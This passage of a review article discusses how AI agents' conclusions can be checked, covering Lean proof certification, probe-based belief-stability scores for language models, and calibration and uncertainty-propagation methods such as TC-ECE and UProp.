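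In Lean, the author states every lemma in exact terms, and a small core program checks that each inference in its proof obeys the rules of logic. A later lemma can use only what an earlier one established. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean tracks the gap automatically and can report it for every theorem that depends on it. The memory products in Kwon's experiments did not ensure that doubts about a claim stayed attached to it.

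Length therefore hardly reduces confidence in such a proof. If 10,000 unchecked lemmas each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 22,000. Once Lean has accepted them, the main remaining risks are a bug in its core program and a final theorem whose formal statement doesn't mean what readers think it does. These risks apply to the proof as a whole, so they are about as large for 10 lemmas as for 10,000.

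People can even rely on a theorem before they understand its proof. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate, though apparently no human had understood it yet. Only some of the release's results have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

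### What the checker doesn't cover

Lean can certify a formal theorem even if the argument that people read is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative for x between −1 and 1. The chatbot was told to write this argument in Lean, but it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore checked the chatbot's corrected proof and not the user's reasoning.

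Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the written version bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say mathematicians still need to review the written lemmas before using them elsewhere.

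Most agent tasks have no such checker because nobody has stated formally what a correct result would be. Translating informal language into formal statements is a serious obstacle even in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and that in this respect the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their result concerns the worst case, and most sentences are far easier, but a request to "remove duplicate customers" is much less precise than a typical theorem.

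Many of an agent's conclusions also concern facts that logic alone can't establish. An agent can't deduce from a log file that the cache causes the bug, because the log may be incomplete and another fault may produce the same entries. A compiler can reject a badly typed program, and a database can refuse two customers with the same account number, but neither can establish that "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" are the same person.

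## Measuring which conclusions can be relied on

When no compiler or proof checker can check a claim, an agent needs another way to judge how reliable the claim is. Some researchers score each claim by how consistent it is with the model's other claims. Others track an agent's confidence throughout a run.

### A stability score for language models

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn Leitgeb's stability condition into a score in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They imagine a model that gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The first two beliefs look equally strong on their own, but the belief that Oslo is in Norway conflicts with another claim the model hasn't ruled out.

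They call the score graded belief stability. For a belief *b*, it is

(number of claims *x* for which P(*b* given *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x*).

Here *x* stands for each other claim the model believes or is undecided about, and *t* is the threshold for belief. Under Leitgeb's condition, *b* is unstable if even one such claim pushes it below the threshold. The graded version gives *b* a score of 0.9 if 900 of 1,000 such claims leave it at or above the threshold.

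Dies and colleagues estimated what a model believes using probes, small classifiers that read the model's hidden states as it processes a statement. Each probe gives the probabilities that the statement is true, false or neither. The statements covered three domains: city locations ("The city of Surat is located in India"), the uses of medical drugs, and word definitions. The "neither" statements used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is its most probable label, and as undecided if "neither" is. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in a domain.

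A second probe estimates the conditional probabilities from sentences of the form "Given *x*, *b*". In its training data, such a sentence had the label "neither" if *x* was false and the same label as *b* otherwise.

The study tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, dating from February 2024 to March 2025 and ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. In each domain, each model had 600 to 715 beliefs and more than 1,000 claims to test them against, which made roughly 700,000 to a million sentences.

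### What the score predicts

For the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for definitions. A belief's probability explained 46, 39 and 47 percent of the variation in stability, respectively, so more than half of the variation in each domain had some other source.

Random measurement error can't be the whole explanation, because different models tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually stable for their probability. The correlation was positive for 99 percent of model pairs, though the median in each domain was only 0.23 to 0.31. As Dies and colleagues acknowledge, all the models processed the same statements and were tested with the same kind of probe, so features of the wording could also produce this agreement.

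They then tested whether stability predicts behavior. They paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability, and asked the model whether each one was true. After it answered, they raised three objections that contained no new evidence, such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each objection, they measured how far the probability of the model's original answer had moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

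The differences were small, with medians of 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95 percent interval lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and it included zero in the other 24. If each combination were equally likely to go either way, 30 or more of the 36 would go the predicted way only about once in 29,000 tries. The combinations aren't independent, since they share statements and related models, but the overall direction is probably real. The measure counts movement in both directions, so it includes cases where a model becomes more confident after an objection.

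### How the score differs from Leitgeb's condition

Leitgeb's threshold is at least one half, which prevents anyone from believing both a claim and its negation. With three labels, however, "true" can be the most probable label with a probability of just over a third. The threshold was below one half in at least 20 of the 36 combinations, and the lowest was 0.357. At that level, a belief passes even if the probe gives it a 0.36 chance of being true and a 0.40 chance of being false.

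The score also tests a belief against only one other claim at a time, whereas Leitgeb's condition covers anything compatible with the belief, including several claims together. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 that the cache causes a bug, and two possible findings would each be four times as likely if the bug had another cause. Either finding alone lowers the credence to 9/13, or about 0.69. If the findings are independent given the cause, both together lower it to 9/25, or 0.36. The score would not reflect the risk that both findings together would overturn a belief that neither would overturn alone.

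A more basic difference is that most of the sentences join unrelated facts, such as the locations of two cities. Learning where Surat is should not change anyone's view of where Oslo is, so a coherent reasoner would score close to 1 on nearly every belief about cities. The training labels also favor scores close to 1, because if *b* is true and *x* is not false, the correct label for "Given *x*, *b*" is always "true", whether or not *x* is evidence about *b*. A low score therefore seems to show mainly that adding other text makes a true statement harder for the probe to recognize as true. That may be a useful sign of fragility, but it doesn't show that relevant evidence would overturn the belief.

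A second way of calculating the score supports this reading. When Dies and colleagues left out the probability of "neither", scores in all three domains moved close to 1. The two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

The study did not test agents on tasks, and its claims were general facts rather than conclusions reached during a run. An agent with 40 conclusions could test one of them by stating each of the other 39 in a "Given" sentence. The most useful result might be the list of claims that pushed the conclusion below the threshold, because the agent could check those first. The test would require access to the model's hidden states and a probe trained on labelled examples of similar claims. Such examples are hard to get for a claim like "the cache causes the bug". A high score also wouldn't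 show that the conclusion is true. Dies and colleagues point out that a false judgment would be highly stable if it resisted all counterevidence.

### Confidence at checkpoints

An agent can also estimate at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues, who showed that an agent can be calibrated on each step but not on the whole run, propose scoring these estimates with trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It groups similar estimates and measures the gap between each group's average estimate and the share of its estimates that came from successful runs. TC-ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 estimates average 0.8 but only 60 come from successful runs, that group's gap is 0.2.

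They tried this on 300 HotpotQA questions, which Qwen2.5-32B answered by searching for articles in at most six steps. The agent succeeded on 66 percent of the questions and made 954 estimates. In the table, squared error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). AUROC is the probability that an estimate from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, so random estimates would score about 0.5.

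| Estimate | TC-ECE | Calibration error at the worst step | Squared error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| The same, rescaled using results from other runs | 0.028 | 0.260 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of the agent's step confidences | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.226 | 0.630 |

The stated estimates were no more accurate than always answering 50 percent, which would give a squared error of 0.25. Rescaling nearly eliminated the overall calibration error but did not help distinguish successful runs from failures.

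The rescaled estimates also show how an overall average can hide errors. Suppose an agent always reports a 70 percent chance of success, and the actual success rate is 80 percent at early checkpoints and 60 percent at an equal number of late ones. Its overall error is zero, but it is overconfident by 10 points late in its runs, when it may be about to act on its conclusions. Small samples can make the worst step look bad by chance, so Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated agent for comparison. Chance could easily explain the ratio of worst-step to overall error for the original estimates, but not for the rescaled ones.

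Across the experiments, which covered four models and included ALFWorld runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. The number of steps can be informative because long runs are often going badly. The product of step confidences may benefit from the same pattern, since it can only stay level or fall as a run continues. Run length varied little in the HotpotQA experiment, where 201 of the 300 runs took exactly three steps.

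Even a good checkpoint estimate would apply to the whole run, not to any one premise. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after a failed test, the agent has reason to review its conclusions but still has to work out which one is wrong.

### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

UProp, a method for estimating an agent's uncertainty, is designed to include the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier choices. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Paris, and the agent is equally likely to choose Paris in France or Paris in Texas. Once it has chosen, it will certainly search for hotels in that city, so a score based only on the search step shows no uncertainty. An agent loses track of this inherited uncertainty when it accepts an intermediate conclusion.

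Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of a decision *yₜ* into two parts:

H(*yₜ*) = H(*yₜ* given *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*) + I(*yₜ*; *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the earlier decisions reveal about the current one. In the hotel example, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is inherited.

Calculating the inherited doubt exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples ten alternative decisions at each step, follows one of them to the next step, and repeats the whole run ten times. A five-step task therefore takes 500 sampled decisions instead of five. UProp estimates the inherited doubt from how much the earlier alternatives differ in wording from the decision the agent followed. The current decision cancels out of the final formula, so the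 estimate doesn't account for whether a later step depends on an earlier choice. For example, uncertainty about the name of a temporary file raises the estimate for later steps that never use the file.

Duan and colleagues used five models to test how well UProp predicts success. On tasks in a Linux system, its average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best rival, which averaged each step's own uncertainty. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, UProp scored 0.628 against 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered the Linux scores by 4.4 to 6.7 points. This drop overstates the inherited part's contribution, because what remained averaged about 0.72, which is worse than the simple average of step uncertainties. The 2.3-point lead over the best rival is a better estimate of that contribution.

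### A less encouraging test

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested several kinds of confidence score on agents that use software tools and talk to simulated users. Five models worked on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench (15 combinations of model and domain) and on a separate set of function-calling tasks.

Some of the scores followed the idea behind SAUP, an earlier method that weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation. For example, a step could count for more if the conversation had drifted from the original request. The best of these propagated scores had an average AUROC of 0.434 across the 15 combinations. An AUROC below 0.5 means failed runs tended to receive higher confidence scores than successful ones. The best simple rule, which used only the model's probability for its last action, reached 0.53.

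Bouchard and Chauhan did not test UProp, so this result does not refute it. They also describe their SAUP-style scores as adaptations, because their data lacked some of the information SAUP uses. The weighting made almost no difference, since giving every step the same weight still resulted in 0.426. The problem is more likely the step scores, which came from the probabilities of the words in each action, whereas UProp measures how much repeated decisions differ. The tasks also mattered. On the function-calling tasks, one of the propagated scores did better than chance for four of the five models.

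The comparison also included scores that don't try to propagate uncertainty. The last column takes the best score of each kind for every combination of model and dataset, then averages these results.

| Kind of score | Extra work | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words in each action | None | 0.628 |
| The model judges its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions across repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.705 |
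| Agreement on the final message | Three more runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
| A second model judges whether the runs had the same outcome | Three more runs and three model calls | 0.686 |

These averages overstate performance because they use the best score, picked after the results were known. The Overstatement is largest for word probabilities, which had the most versions to pick from. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one word-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all steps and 0.23 when taken from only the first. A model's judgment of its own run was also unreliable. One version had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks but 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks.

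Agreement between runs can be misleading because agents can consistently make the same mistake, a problem Mehta and Datta also found when they compared hidden states across runs. GPT-4o mini solved only 11 percent of the telecom tasks, so the second model was mostly comparing failed runs with each other, and its AUROC fell to 0.34. An agent can therefore use repeated runs to find questions that are still open, but not to confirm that a question is settled.

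All the scores in the table apply to finished runs, but an agent has to decide whether to accept a claim partway through. Bouchard and Chauhan came closest to this when they kept the conversation fixed and had GPT-4o mini re-choose only its next action. On airline tasks, agreement between these choices had an AUROC of at most 0.588, compared with 0.647 for the best score based on complete new runs. The new runs might do better because they also repeat the early choices, which stay the same in the fixed conversation. But there were only 50 airline tasks, of which the agent solved 12, so the difference could be due to chance.

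### From a score to a decision

When deciding whether to check a claim, an agent also has to consider how serious a mistake would be. Lin and colleagues express this as an "intervention advantage", the expected value of stepping in minus the expected value of carrying on. For example, an agent may be as likely to email the wrong person as to open the wrong file, but the email is the more serious mistake because the agent can't take it back.

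The agent can decide whether to check a conclusion the same way it decides whether to question a user, by weighing the effort of checking against the expected harm of being wrong. Suppose it has credence 0.95 that the cache caused the problem, and reading a log for 2 minutes would show whether it did. If a mistaken repair would waste 30 minutes, reading the log saves an expected 1.5 minutes and isn't worth doing. If the repair could destroy records that take 10 hours to restore, reading the log saves an expected 30 minutes.

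This calculation requires a calibrated probability that the particular claim is true. Graded stability doesn't provide one, but it could help the agent choose which of ten conclusions to check first. UProp could similarly help identify an early choice worth reopening. Checkpoint estimates are probabilities, but they concern the whole task, and in the HotpotQA test they were poorly calibrated before rescaling.

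The experiments also provide little evidence that agents do better when they act on these scores. Duan and colleagues found that choosing the least uncertain of ten attempts raised success on the Linux tasks, but the choice was made after the agent had finished all ten. To find out whether a score helps an agent decide what to accept, researchers would have to let the score trigger checks during a run and compare the results with those from the same number of checks at random steps.
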